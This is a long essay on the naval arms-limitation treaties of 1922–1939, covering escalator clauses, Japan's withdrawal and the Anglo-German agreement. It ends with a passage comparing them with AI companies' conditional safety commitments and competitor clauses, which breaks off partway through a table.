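Japan's share, at the 1930 destroyer ratio, was about 28,000 tons. Its navy wanted to take 11,059 tons of that in destroyers and 15,598 in submarines, according to Papers Past's *Old Naval Vessels*. But Article 21 gave the other parties an increase only in the class the first government had named, and Britain had named destroyers. The treaty let a navy move some tonnage between destroyers and light cruisers, but not into submarines. The American Navy Secretary, Claude Swanson, told reporters that the plan would violate the treaty, according to the Southland Times' *Japan's Naval Plans* (1936). Washington asked Japan to invoke Article 21 for submarines. That would give the United States and Britain the right to keep extra submarines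 too, as the Poverty Bay Herald's *Japanese Navy* (1936) explained.

Japan agreed on 17 December. *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman* records that a secretary from the Japanese embassy said his government was ready to invoke Article 21 because of "the requirements of national defense in the present international situation". The State Department's written answer accepted Japan as "the sole judge" of its own security, provided that Japan used Article 21, the treaty's only method for raising the limits.

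On the same day, the head of the British navy, Sir Samuel Hoare, told Parliament that Britain would use the clause again, to keep five old cruisers. In Hansard (1936), the record of parliamentary debates, he cites the "deterioration of the general international situation". Neither Hoare nor the Japanese secretary mentioned new construction by an outside power, the only reason the article allowed for using the clause. Britain's July notice had followed the article fairly closely, but by December the condition had become a formality because none of the three governments wanted to challenge another's reasons.

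*British and Japanese Naval Policy* (The Press, 1936) reports that both governments gave formal notice in Washington on 28 December. In a note the next day, Saito told the Americans that Japan would keep the *Tsushima*, an old 3,120-ton cruiser, in response to Britain's five cruisers. The note is strong evidence that the escalator clause was used, since it names the article, the country that had invoked it and the five British ships.

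The clause had very little effect on the fleets, which may explain why a historian could overlook it. The totals in the 1930 treaty were ceilings for 31 December 1936, the day the treaty expired. The escalation of 1936 only saved old ships from being scrapped in the treaty's last months. No navy built a new ship under Article 21. When a member of Parliament asked whether the cruiser decision would affect the other two powers' building programmes, Hoare replied "Certainly not".

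### The treaty of March 1936

By then the United States, Britain and France had signed a successor treaty, on 25 March 1936, which set no limits on the size of fleets. In a statement to a Senate committee, reproduced on ibiblio, the American delegate Norman Davis explained that every naval power at the conference except Britain and the United States had refused to continue the ratios. Davis hoped that a more flexible treaty "may be more enduring".

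The remaining limits, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, applied to individual ships. A battleship could still displace up to 35,000 tons, but the maximum for an aircraft carrier fell from 27,000 tons to 23,000. The signatories agreed not to lay down any cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, or of more than 8,000 tons, before 1943. They also promised not to build any capital ships of between 10,000 and 17,500 tons in that period, which ruled out what would in effect have been oversized cruisers. The definition of a carrier changed again, from a ship designed exclusively to carry aircraft to one designed "primarily" to do so.

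The treaty's main innovation was advance notice. Under the 1930 rules, governments had to report a cruiser within a month after laying it down. Now each government had to send the others its building programme in the first four months of the year, and report each ship's dimensions, speed, engines and guns at least four months before starting work. An important change to the design restarted the four months. The reports were confidential and, as before, nobody inspected the ships. But a rival that learned of a design before the keel was laid had time to change its own plans.

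The drafters also split the single escalator clause of 1930 into several, each with its own trigger.

| Clause | Trigger | Who judged | What a party could then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922, Article XXI | Any change of circumstances | The worried power | Call a conference |
| 1930, Article 21 | New building by a power outside Part III | The worried power | Exceed its total in a class at once; the others could follow in proportion |
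| 1936, Article 4 | A Washington power's failure to accept the 14-inch gun limit by 1 April 1937 | Nobody; the change was automatic | Mount 16-inch guns |
| 1936, Article 6 | Any power's cruiser building | The worried power | Build cruisers of up to 10,000 tons; the others could follow |
| 1936, Article 24 | A party's entry into war | The party at war | Suspend any or all obligations |
| 1936, Article 25 | An outsider's ship that broke the size limits | Not specified | Exceed the size limits after three months of consultation |
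| 1936, Article 26 | Any other change of circumstances | The worried power | Depart from that year's programme after three months |

Under Article 26, a party could not treat another signatory's shipbuilding within the limits as a change of circumstances, so the treaty gave no protection against a rival that built many lawful ships.

Article 25, which covered outside powers' battleships, was stricter than the 1930 version. A government could invoke it only if an outside power had authorised, built or acquired a ship above the limits, whereas the 1930 version had let a government act on its own opinion that an outsider's building threatened it. The obvious outsider was Japan, which had no duty to report anything.

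### The 14-inch gun

The treaty cut the largest battleship gun from 16 inches to 14, but the cut would last only if all five Washington powers agreed to it by 1 April 1937. Japan, which had refused to sign the treaty, could therefore veto the cut. Navy General Board notes that the tonnage limit stayed at 35,000, contrary to a common belief that this clause also raised it.

Western officials had reason to doubt that Japan would agree. Grew (1936), in *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State*, reported in December that naval attachés in Tokyo did not expect Japan to go back to the 14-inch gun and thought it might build battleships of 50,000 tons. The British ambassador had told Grew in confidence that the Japanese navy was testing 18-inch guns. Japan's navy minister had said publicly that the navy would keep its construction plans secret because publishing them would lead the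 country into a ruinous competition.

Early in 1937 Britain prepared a last appeal to Japan to accept the 14-inch limit on battleship guns. Hull described the plan in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*. Britain would tell Tokyo that the other main naval powers had all accepted the limit, apart from an exception for two Soviet ships, and that Japan had to decide whether to be the only one opposed. An earlier approach through the Japanese ambassador in London had failed, apparently because of Nagano, the admiral who had led the walkout a year before and was now navy minister. Japan did not agree by the deadline, and the limit for everyone went back to 16 inches.

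Britain could not take advantage of this, because it had begun the *King George V* and the *Prince of Wales* three months before the deadline. Battleship guns and turrets take years to make, so the Admiralty had chosen the calibre before it could know whether the limit would hold. Britain laid down three more ships of the class that year, and all five carried ten 14-inch guns.

The Americans started later and could wait to settle the gun size. Roosevelt ordered two battleships in January 1937, and the designers of the *North Carolina* class planned for twelve 14-inch guns, in turrets that could be exchanged for ones carrying nine 16-inch guns. After the deadline, the U.S. State Department telegraphed the British, French, Italian and Japanese governments to ask whether they would keep to 14 inches anyway, since the President had to decide soon. Japan refused, and the two ships received 16-inch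 guns but kept armour designed to resist 14-inch shells.

The weight of a shell of a given shape grows with the cube of its diameter, so a 16-inch shell weighs about 1.5 times as much as a 14-inch one. On that basis, the *North Carolina*'s nine guns fired about a third more weight in a single salvo than the *King George V*'s ten. Britain got its first new ship in December 1940, four months before the United States got the *North Carolina*. The limit, which depended on Japan's answer, set back both navies, but it set Britain back more because Britain had acted on it before the answer came.

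### The question to Tokyo

When Japan laid down the *Yamato* in November 1937, it kept secret the ship's 18-inch guns and its displacement, which was almost twice the treaty limit. Building the ship broke no agreement, because Japan's treaty obligations had ended in December 1936, but the *Yamato* was the kind of ship Article 25 was written to address.

By early 1938 the three signatories had heard repeated reports of Japanese ships above the limits, and one member of Parliament mentioned a figure of 43,000 tons. On 5 February the signatories' ambassadors in Tokyo delivered separate notes stating that their governments would resume their liberty of action unless Japan gave explicit assurances that the reports were unfounded. Eden described the notes to Parliament two days later (Hansard, 1938).

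Japan refused a week later. Eden told Parliament that it would not supply the information or discuss limits on the size of ships and guns. According to the summary of its note in Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan offered talks on total tonnage instead and saw no logic in assuming that a country was building oversized ships because it kept silent about them. The objection was fair in the abstract, but Japan had by then been building the oversized *Yamato* for three months.

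The Japanese ambassador in London seems to have wanted a way out. *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* reported on 1 March that he had asked the Foreign Office, on his own initiative, what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British suggested a statement that Japan was not building and did not intend to build ships outside the limits, with maximum tonnages and calibres, and due warning of any change. Japan could not have given this assurance truthfully. The British saw no objection to giving Japan the same information in return, and would not need to publish the figures. They were not hopeful, but told the Americans that they "knew" the ambassador had passed the conversation on to Tokyo, which may mean that they were reading his telegrams.

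The signatories now had to decide whether the condition in Article 25 had been met. The French could not establish with certainty that Japan was building such ships. Hull (1938), in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, admitted on 8 March that there was "no completely convincing evidence". He preferred Article 26, under which Japan's refusal to give information could count as a change of circumstances. But Article 26 mentions only departures from the annual programme, so Hull had to strain its wording to cover the size limits too.

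A few days later Hull gave way on the article and offered an inference in place of the missing evidence. In *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he proposed telling the other parties that Japan's refusal "leaves no alternative" but to accept the reports as true. The inference was reasonable here, because Japan had received a direct question, knew what would follow from a refusal and could have answered in private. It would have been a poor general rule, since a government can have honest reasons for secrecy, and countries outside a treaty have not agreed to answer its members' questions.

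### Forty-five thousand tons

By 1 April 1938 the United States had invoked the escalator clause. France declined to invoke it unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons, according to Papers Past's *Navy Strength*. Japanese naval sources told a news agency that escalation might compel Japan to change its plans and build bigger ships. According to standard naval references, the keel of the *Musashi*, the *Yamato*'s sister ship, was laid on 29 March, three days earlier.

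Germany took a similar line. The Wairarapa Times-Age's *Size of Battleships* (1938) reported that on 14 April a newspaper associated with Hermann Göring had argued that Germany was free to build 42,000-ton battleships if Britain began to. The *Bismarck*, which Germany had declared at 35,000 tons, was already under construction at almost exactly 42,000 tons.

Article 25 required the parties to spend three months trying to keep the departures small. The Americans at first wanted no upper limit on tonnage or guns. France feared that this would encourage the continental navies to build bigger ships, possibly in the smaller classes as well. Britain's separate agreements with Germany and the Soviet Union required it to announce a definite programme. On 12 April Kennedy reported, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, the British view that any reasonable limit,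 "even a high one", was better than none.

On 3 May Hull offered 45,000 tons, the lowest figure the United States could accept, with guns still limited to 16 inches. The British argued for less, and later that month Hull told them the choice was 45,000 tons or complete freedom for each power. The three governments signed a protocol setting the limit at 45,000 tons on 30 June, and Britain signed a similar one with Germany the same day. The First Lord of the Admiralty, Duff Cooper, explained that Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the present (Hansard, 1938).

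The new limit came nearly eight months after Japan laid down the *Yamato* and almost five months after the notes of February. It was also based on a wrong estimate of Japan's new battleships, which the negotiators put at about 43,000 tons.

The higher limit came too late for the *King George V* and *North Carolina* classes, which stayed at a nominal 35,000 tons. Britain laid down two 40,000-ton ships with 16-inch guns in 1939, but it stopped work after war broke out and never finished them. The first American ship of 45,000 tons, the *Iowa*, entered service in February 1943, fourteen months after the *Yamato*.

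The treaty explains only a small part of that gap. The diplomacy took five months, but the United States did not lay down the *Iowa* until June 1940, two years after it gained the right to do so. In the meantime it began four more battleships of 35,000 tons.

### The Anglo-German agreement

Britain had made a second conditional bargain in June 1935, with Germany. The Versailles treaty of 1919 had restricted Germany to a small fleet without submarines, and Hitler had openly repudiated its military terms that March. Britain preferred an agreed limit to an unlimited German navy. According to German History in Documents and Images, Britain hoped to prevent a naval race like the one before 1914 and to keep its own supremacy.

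Germany promised to keep its fleet at or below 35% of the British Commonwealth's tonnage. The British limits then totaled about 1.2 million tons, so Germany was allowed about 420,000. Germany's limit would rise with the British fleet, so ships Britain built against Japan also increased what Germany could have. If Britain had added the five *King George V* battleships without scrapping any old ones, Germany would have gained the right to another 61,000 tons, nearly two battleships.

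Germany accepted a submarine limit of 45% of the British total, with an option to build up to parity after notice and friendly discussion. Some accounts therefore give the limit as 45% and others as parity. Germany gave notice in December 1938 that it would use the option.

The agreement had its own clause about outsiders, much weaker than Article 21. Germany would keep to the 35% ratio "in all circumstances", so it could not use the French or Soviet fleet as a reason to exceed it. If abnormal building by other countries violently upset the general balance, Germany could only invite Britain to examine the situation, according to NavWeaps' *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*. On paper, that gave Britain more assurance than it had from any other power.

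Hitler ended the 1935 Anglo-German Naval Agreement in a speech on 28 April 1939, four weeks after Britain had promised to defend Poland. WW2DB's *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement* argues that Germany's offer had been "naturally conditional" on a friendly British policy, and that Britain had abandoned this policy by trying to encircle Germany. The 1935 terms contain no such condition. British officials pointed out that the agreement was explicitly permanent and had no denunciation clause, as Papers Past's *German Navy* reported. Germany also ended part of a 1937 agreement that had extended the 1936 treaty's rules to Germany, according to *Notenwechsel über die deutsch-britischen Flottenvereinbarungen* (1939), a printing of the diplomatic exchange.

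Japan had left by the exit clause, with two years' notice, while Germany gave none. Germany's agreement had no exit clause, which made it easier to leave quickly because there was no procedure for Germany to visibly break. Both countries left when the limits were about to constrain them. Germany had not yet built up to its 35% limit, but in January 1939 Hitler had approved the Z Plan, a programme that would have taken the fleet well past it.

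### Did the clauses prolong restraint?

Article 21 probably made the 1930 limits possible. Britain would have been reckless to accept a fixed total while France and Italy stayed free to build, and without a British total there would have been no American or Japanese one. In terms of the restraint games, the clause made it less dangerous to hold back while another power did not, so Britain could wait and see, which it did for six years. Each power judged for itself whether it was threatened, so the clause was open to abuse, but the right of the others to match any increase removed most of the advantage of inventing a threat.

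The clauses of 1936 did less for restraint. They were meant to keep Britain, France and the United States together if Japan built outside the limits, and Japan was doing so within a year of the treaties' expiry. No escalator clause can protect a limit for long when the strongest outsider has decided to ignore it. Article 25 still had some value, because the signatories moved together from 35,000 tons to 45,000 instead of abandoning limits altogether. Britain and France talked the Americans out of unlimited size in those three months, which they might not have managed if each government had announced its departure separately.

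Critics can fairly object that the clauses also rewarded secrecy, because a power that hid its building kept its rivals at the old limit until they had enough evidence or suspicion to act. The *King George V* class is the best case for this view. But Japan's rivals had no agreement that could have made it open its shipyards, and they lost more time to their own budgets and building schedules than to the three months in Article 25. The gun limit, which changed automatically on a fixed date, did more harm to the power that relied on it than the slower Article 25 procedure did.

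### Suspension in September 1939

Britain went to war with Germany on 3 September 1939 and released itself from the 1936 treaty the same day. Newspapers, including the Gisborne Herald in *Treaties Denounced* (1939), reported that it was "denouncing" the naval treaties. In its note, which the U.S. State Department (1939) copied to the British ambassador in Washington, Britain instead "suspends" all its obligations under the treaty, as Article 24 allowed a party at war to do. The difference mattered legally because the parties to a suspended treaty had to consult after the fighting about when it would apply again.

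France sent a similar note on 10 September. The United States, being neutral, could not use the war clause, but Article 24 allowed the other parties to suspend their obligations if consultation produced no agreement. Hull consulted the French and Italian governments on 21 September, asking what they intended and telling them that the United States meant to suspend. It did so on 2 October, as Hull (1939) informed the British in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*. All three original signatories had released themselves within a month. The treaty expired on 31 December 1942, during the war, so they never had to decide when to resume it.

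## What the naval treaties achieved

From 1922 to 1939 the largest navies built their ships under some form of agreed limit. Defenders of the treaties credit them with stopping a ruinous battleship race. Critics think the treaties left Britain and the United States weak when war came. A third view is that they were mainly a way for Britain to slow other countries' shipbuilding. Good evidence supports each view, partly because the views concern different decades and navies.

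### The race that stopped

Japan completed no new battleship between the *Mutsu* in 1921 and the *Yamato* in 1941. Neither Britain nor the United States completed one between 1927 and the end of 1940.

The saving mattered most to Japan. *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, by the naval historian John Maurer in *The National Interest*, reports that Japan's naval budget rose from 85 million yen in 1915 to 484 million in 1921, when it made up almost a third of state spending and the economy shrank by more than 8%. Takahashi Korekiyo, then prime minister, told parliament that the conference would let Japan cut military spending and "have a little surplus for the future". Mutinous soldiers shot him in his bed in February 1936, when he was finance minister and again resisting the armed services' demands.

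Costlow doubts that the treaty deserves the credit, arguing that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made. In 1919 Britain had told its armed forces to plan as if there would be no great war for ten years. Kato Tomosaburo said privately that there was "no chance of building an eight-eight fleet" and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. These are good reasons not to count the full cost of the cancelled fleets as a saving. But none of the three governments could be sure that the other two would also give up their building plans, and the treaty removed that uncertainty.

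Relations improved only partly. Japan's civilian governments cooperated with Britain and the United States for most of the 1920s, but the Japanese navy was already planning for war with America, and a dispute over cruisers strained relations between London and Washington until the compromise of 1930.

Navies also spent more on aircraft carriers than their admirals would have chosen. Hoffman found that the US Navy's General Board regularly asked for carriers after 1922 but ranked them last among its requests and battleship modernisation first. In 1934, with the end of the building halt in sight, the navy wanted seven battleships and one carrier. Without the treaty, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* would have been battlecruisers. British and Japanese admirals had similar priorities, so no navy gained on the others.

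### Limits and actual fleets

The table combines Hoffman's cruiser and carrier tonnages, the treaty maximums for the end of 1936 from Hansard's *Naval Armaments*, and ship counts from the treaties and standard naval references. The 1941 carrier count excludes small escort carriers.

| | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships kept, 1922 | 18 | 22 | 10 | 56% |
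| Modern cruisers built or building, 1927, tons | 155,000 | – | 214,000 | 138% |
| Capital ships kept, 1930 | 15 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Aircraft carriers, 1936, tons | under 85,000 | – | 79,000 | at least 93% |
| Treaty maximum in all limited classes, end of 1936, tons | 1,139,200 | 1,151,450 | 714,120 | 63% |
| Capital ships, 6 December 1941 | 17 | 15 | 10 | 59% |
| Aircraft carriers, 6 December 1941 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 129% |

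Japan stayed at or just under 60% of American strength in capital ships, which hardly anyone was allowed to build. It drew level or went ahead in classes that the United States was allowed to build but didn't. If both navies had filled their allowances, Japan would have had 63% of the American tonnage at the end of 1936. It actually had about 70%, and its destroyers and submarines were newer. The difference in tonnage came mostly from American underbuilding.

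Congress had started cutting the navy before there was a treaty. It rejected President Wilson's 1919 request to double the 1916 programme, slowed the programme itself, and cut the money for crews below what the existing ships needed. After the treaty, naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 wartime level and stayed near there until 1934. Between 1923 and 1932 Congress authorised one carrier, six submarines and just over twenty other warships, and then stretched out their construction. Hoover did not ask for any new ships. Until 1930 no treaty limited the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines, so the limits cannot explain the shortage in those classes.

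Britain, by contrast, laid down nearly as much warship tonnage between 1922 and 1926 as Japan and the United States combined. Its building slowed sharply only later, under the 1930 treaty and the Depression.

In the mid-1930s the treaty limits helped the American navy. "Treaty strength" gave the navy's supporters in Congress a definite figure to argue for, and the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934 adopted it. By 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. In July 1940, after France fell, Congress authorised 1,325,000 tons of new warships in a single act, more than the treaties had allowed for the entire American fleet in 1936.

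### Did the treaties disarm the democracies?

Kaufman (1990), in *Arms Control During the Pre-Nuclear Era*, made the case against the treaties at book length. The main difficulty with that case is that no treaty stopped Congress from building up to the limits. Costlow answers that the treaties created expectations of further cuts, so Congress hesitated to pay for new ships that the next conference might scrap. In Britain, according to a study that Costlow quotes, politicians' hopes for further reductions made it unwise for the Admiralty to ask for more carriers. Some of this must be true, since governments held or planned a naval conference every few years. It is hard to say how much of the effect came from the treaties, because the Depression and a widespread dislike of military spending pushed in the same direction. Krepon, on Arms Control Wonk, notes that Stimson did not believe the treaties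 had lulled the country, though Stimson had led the American delegation in 1930 and so had a reputation to protect.

The critics' best evidence concerns British shipyards. The 1930 treaty postponed replacement battleships for five years and cut the number of cruisers Britain could build, just as orders for merchant ships collapsed. Between 1929 and 1935, Britain lost about half of its capacity to build warships, including large slipways, skilled workers and makers of armour plate. Civilian orders kept American yards going until 1934, while Japanese, French and Italian yards relied on state orders and subsidies. Nobody can say how much of the British loss the slump would have caused alone, but the treaty took away work the navy had counted on to keep the yards open.

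Critics also blame the treaties for the failure to deter Japan. Costlow cites a Japanese government paper of September 1941, which predicted that American naval preparations would overtake Japan's "after next autumn" and that Japan would then have to surrender "without a fight". That is strong evidence that Japan's leaders were working to a deadline. Maurer and Maurer (2023), in *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition*, argue that Japan's head start in building gave it a "window of opportunity", and that Roosevelt lengthened this window by holding back after Japan's walkout in the hope of tempting it back. This seems too hard on Roosevelt, because the ships of the 1934 act were already under construction.

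Maiolo, in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order*, the text of a 2022 lecture, emphasises Japan's shrinking oil stocks instead. He also argues, mainly on the evidence of land and air forces in 1940, that Britain and France armed early enough and on a sufficient scale, and that winning an arms race did not prevent war. The two explanations of December 1941 are compatible, since the lack of oil explains why Japan thought it had to act and the American shipbuilding programme explains why it did not want to wait. But the treaty limits had expired five years earlier, so the treaties were at most indirectly responsible.

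John Maurer admires the 1922 agreement but calls the attempt to keep the system going in the 1930s a "serious strategic blunder" (quoted in Costlow). The two judgements are consistent because some of the powers that had wanted to stop building in 1922 no longer wanted to by the 1930s.

### If the race had continued

Hoffman estimates that without a treaty Japan would have had 55% of American capital ship strength instead of 60%. At the treaty's American ceiling of 525,000 tons, the difference is 26,250 tons, less than one new battleship. It would also have made little difference to war planning, because the American fleet would have been 1.8 times the size of Japan's instead of 1.67 times, and both ratios are above the 1.5 that each navy thought an attacker needed.

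This estimate assumes that Congress would have paid for the race. American industry could have won it, but Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a disarmament conference. If Congress had left the American ships unfinished while Japan completed even part of its programme, Japan could have ended up with well over 60%. Japan could not have kept spending a third of its budget on the navy for long, so the most likely outcome was a slow, expensive race that neither country finished.

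If Congress would have paid for the ships, the critics are right that the United States gave up a lead, but it was a small one, in ships that would have been nearly twenty years old by 1941. The treaty would also have saved the United States a lot of money, as its defenders claim. If Congress would not have paid, most of that saving disappears, but so does the fleet the critics say was lost, and the treaty would have restrained Japan more than the United States. Both views have weaknesses, but I think the critics' view is weaker because it assumes a Congress more willing to pay than the one in 1921.

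The same doubt applies to Britain. A survey of the literature by Global Maritime History contrasts Correlli Barnett, who blames "hapless" British diplomats for permanently sacrificing naval superiority, with John Ferris, who argues that the treaty reduced the Royal Navy only as fast as other countries' building would have done anyway. Ferris's argument is stronger, given what British ministers knew in 1921. They expected the Americans to outbuild them unless they spent money they did not have, and Lloyd George feared that the United States might also demand harsher terms on Britain's war debt.

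### Did the treaties favour Japan?

Japan did well while it stayed in the treaty system. It nearly filled its carrier quota of 81,000 tons, while the United States left more than 50,000 tons unused. But the quotas favoured the United States, which gained the right to build 54,000 tons more than Japan even though each country had only one small experimental carrier in 1922. Limits also restrained Japan where the United States was not competing. Japan took the lead in modern cruisers while their number was unlimited. In 1930 and 1931, after the London treaty capped cruisers, its building programmes fell to their lowest level since the First World War. The treaty was not the only cause, because the government also wanted to save money.

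Hughes accepted the freeze on Pacific bases, which looks like the clearest concession to Japan, because he expected Congress to refuse the money for Guam and the Philippines. Later events support his judgment. The treaty let the United States fortify Hawaii, but Congress spent almost nothing there. In February 1939, two years after the freeze had lapsed, the House of Representatives voted down money to improve the harbour at Guam.

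Leaving the treaty system gave Japan a real but short advantage. By December 1941 it had more carriers than the United States, but its planners expected it to fall behind within about a year. StrategyPage's *Book Review* of John Jordan's history of the treaty fleets reports that Jordan, unlike many earlier writers, does not think the 1922 treaty was disastrous for any signatory, and for the 1920s he seems to be right.

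### Britain's use of the treaties

The third view, associated with Joseph Maiolo, is that arms control was part of British naval strategy in the 1930s. Britain had lost half its shipbuilding capacity and expected that until about 1941 it could only replace old ships. If every other navy had built at full speed in those years, Britain could not have kept up. The Admiralty therefore wanted its rivals to build slowly and predictably until British yards recovered.

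British officials were willing to drop the ratios because they thought that ranking proud countries in public caused more rivalry than the ratios prevented. They kept the limits on ship size, and wanted advance notice of other countries' building programmes, because a rival that introduced a much larger type would have forced Britain to respond with shipyards it did not have. In the 1935 agreement with Germany, the Admiralty cared less about the 35% ratio than about Germany building ordinary types of ship rather than a fleet of unusual raiders designed to attack British trade.

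It also helps explain why Britain kept quiet about the overweight Italian and German ships. When the Admiralty received evidence of cheating in 1936 and 1937, it judged that the long-term benefits of the system outweighed anything a protest would gain.

The account of the treaties as a British strategy fits the 1930s much better than 1922, when the Americans made the proposal and Britain gave up its claim to the largest navy. The strategy had limited success, because the period of calm that Britain needed ended in 1939. Other navies also understood its purpose. German naval staff officers wrote that the agreements served only to preserve British superiority at the lowest cost, and French admirals had similar suspicions. A limit that mainly protects the leading navy gives the others little reason to stay in the agreement once they think they can catch up.

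### The conditions for agreement

Historians disagree about the treaties' results but mostly agree about what made them possible. One condition was a political settlement in the Pacific. *Sunken Treaties* (Goldman 1994) distinguishes arms control that forms part of a wider settlement from arms control confined to technical limits. The 1922 treaty was part of a wider settlement, while the conferences of 1927, 1930 and 1935 dealt almost entirely with ships. By the 1935 conference Japan had taken Manchuria, a political problem that no agreement on cruisers could have solved.

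Maiolo adds an economic condition. In the 1920s most governments wanted to keep their currencies convertible into gold, which required balanced budgets and so discouraged military spending. The Depression destroyed that system. Maiolo can imagine that, without the Depression, there would have been a stable order led by the United States, Britain and France, with Japan, Germany and Italy inside it. This is speculation, but it usefully corrects accounts that explain the collapse by the treaty texts alone.

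The powers also needed something they could count, and the limits held best where they had it, in the number of capital ships.

Finally, only five powers were involved in 1922. By 1938 Britain was also trying to hold Germany, the Soviet Union and the Scandinavian countries to the rules through separate agreements, and each new naval programme gave another country a reason to build.

Maurer and Maurer would add fear of American shipyards to this list. By the 1930s Japan's naval leaders still knew how much American industry could produce but had come to doubt that American politicians would use that capacity.

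## AI companies' own safety commitments, 2018 to February 2026

The naval powers negotiated their conditions and signed a common text, whereas the first conditional AI commitments came from individual companies, each setting its own conditions.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In 2018 OpenAI published a charter for its effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". OpenAI feared that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI planned to work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success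 in the next two years."

OpenAI's charter did not require the project it would step aside for to hold back in return. That project only had to be careful and ahead, and the charter contains no test for either. The pledge also suits a race with one clear leader. If several companies, including OpenAI, each have an even chance of reaching AGI within two years, none is clearly ahead and none has to step aside. OpenAI meant to be near the front anyway, since the charter states that a company must be at the cutting edge to influence AI's effects on society.

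In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the promise and a cap on its shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026, OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise (Euronews, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only remedy was to share the technology so that nobody has the ring. A promise to help one project finish first fits badly with that view. There is no public sign that OpenAI ever applied the clause to a rival.

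### Thresholds and pauses

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, as it recounts in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Such a policy is a company's published set of rules for keeping the risks from its most capable models at an acceptable level. Anthropic adopted the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023.

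Anthropic (2026) later described the principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". The conditions concerned Anthropic's own models, not its rivals. If a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to have stricter safeguards in place. Each set of safeguards was called an AI Safety Level. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more.

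Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, is the last version with the original promise. Anthropic would test whether a new model was safely below each threshold, and if it could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed that threshold. If the level 3 safeguards were not ready, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it could not do that either, it would replace the model with a weaker one or delete the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. It would also compare any model in training with the one that needed level 3 security. If the new model was at least as capable, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place. It expected to need the harsher steps rarely.

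In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to have the tests for the next safety level ready by the time it built models at the current one. In May it put level 3 into effect without being certain that its models had crossed the threshold. That month it also narrowed the level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, not from the few employees who could steal a model. Anthropic published its reasons for dropping the promise and for narrowing the standard, and neither change required the consent of anyone outside the company.

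OpenAI followed with its own policy within months. The second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two thresholds. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It had not yet specified them. In AI research, one sign of Critical capability would be producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for instance, four weeks), sustained for several months. On paper this rule is stricter than Anthropic's, because the halt would begin without a further decision. But OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical capability, and it could then write the missing standard or change the rule.

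Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, weakened its promise on pausing with each new version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. In May 2024 it wrote that if a model neared a dangerous threshold before safeguards were ready, the laboratory "would put on hold" further deployment or development, or else add protocols such as more precise tests (Google DeepMind, 2024). In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold (Google DeepMind, 2025). Version 3.0, from September 2025, does not mention a hold (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google DeepMind instead set out the conditions under which it would consider the risk acceptable, and noted that safeguards on the use of a model are not a condition for developing it further.

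Governments tried to turn these separate promises into a common one. At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks that defined intolerable risks, and the UK government expected these frameworks before a summit in France in early 2025. In the extreme, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

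That sentence makes no exception for careless rivals, so on its face it is the strongest promise of the period. But each company chose its own thresholds and assessed its own risks, so it could keep the promise by setting thresholds its models would not reach. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published policies, fewer than the number of companies that signed at Seoul on the first day.

### When a rival goes ahead without safeguards

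A company that pauses while a careless rival carries on may lose its position without making anyone safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all addressed this with a competitor clause, which lets a company relax its safeguards if a rival goes ahead without them.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI trace the history of Anthropic's clause on loosening its restrictions. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen them only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and where AI would help in the defence. In October 2024 it replaced this condition with a much more ordinary one, that a competitor had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The new clause was in a footnote to the rule on policy changes.

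The table gives the clauses from the companies' own documents. Anthropic's trust is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the company consults on changes to the policy.

| Policy | What a rival must do | Who judges | What the company may relax | What it must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2, May 2025 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards, so that it poses a serious risk to the world | The chief executive and a responsible scaling officer propose; the board approves after consulting the trust | Its required safeguards, with no stated minimum | The overall risk from AI, including its own; it must also argue for regulation to the US government |
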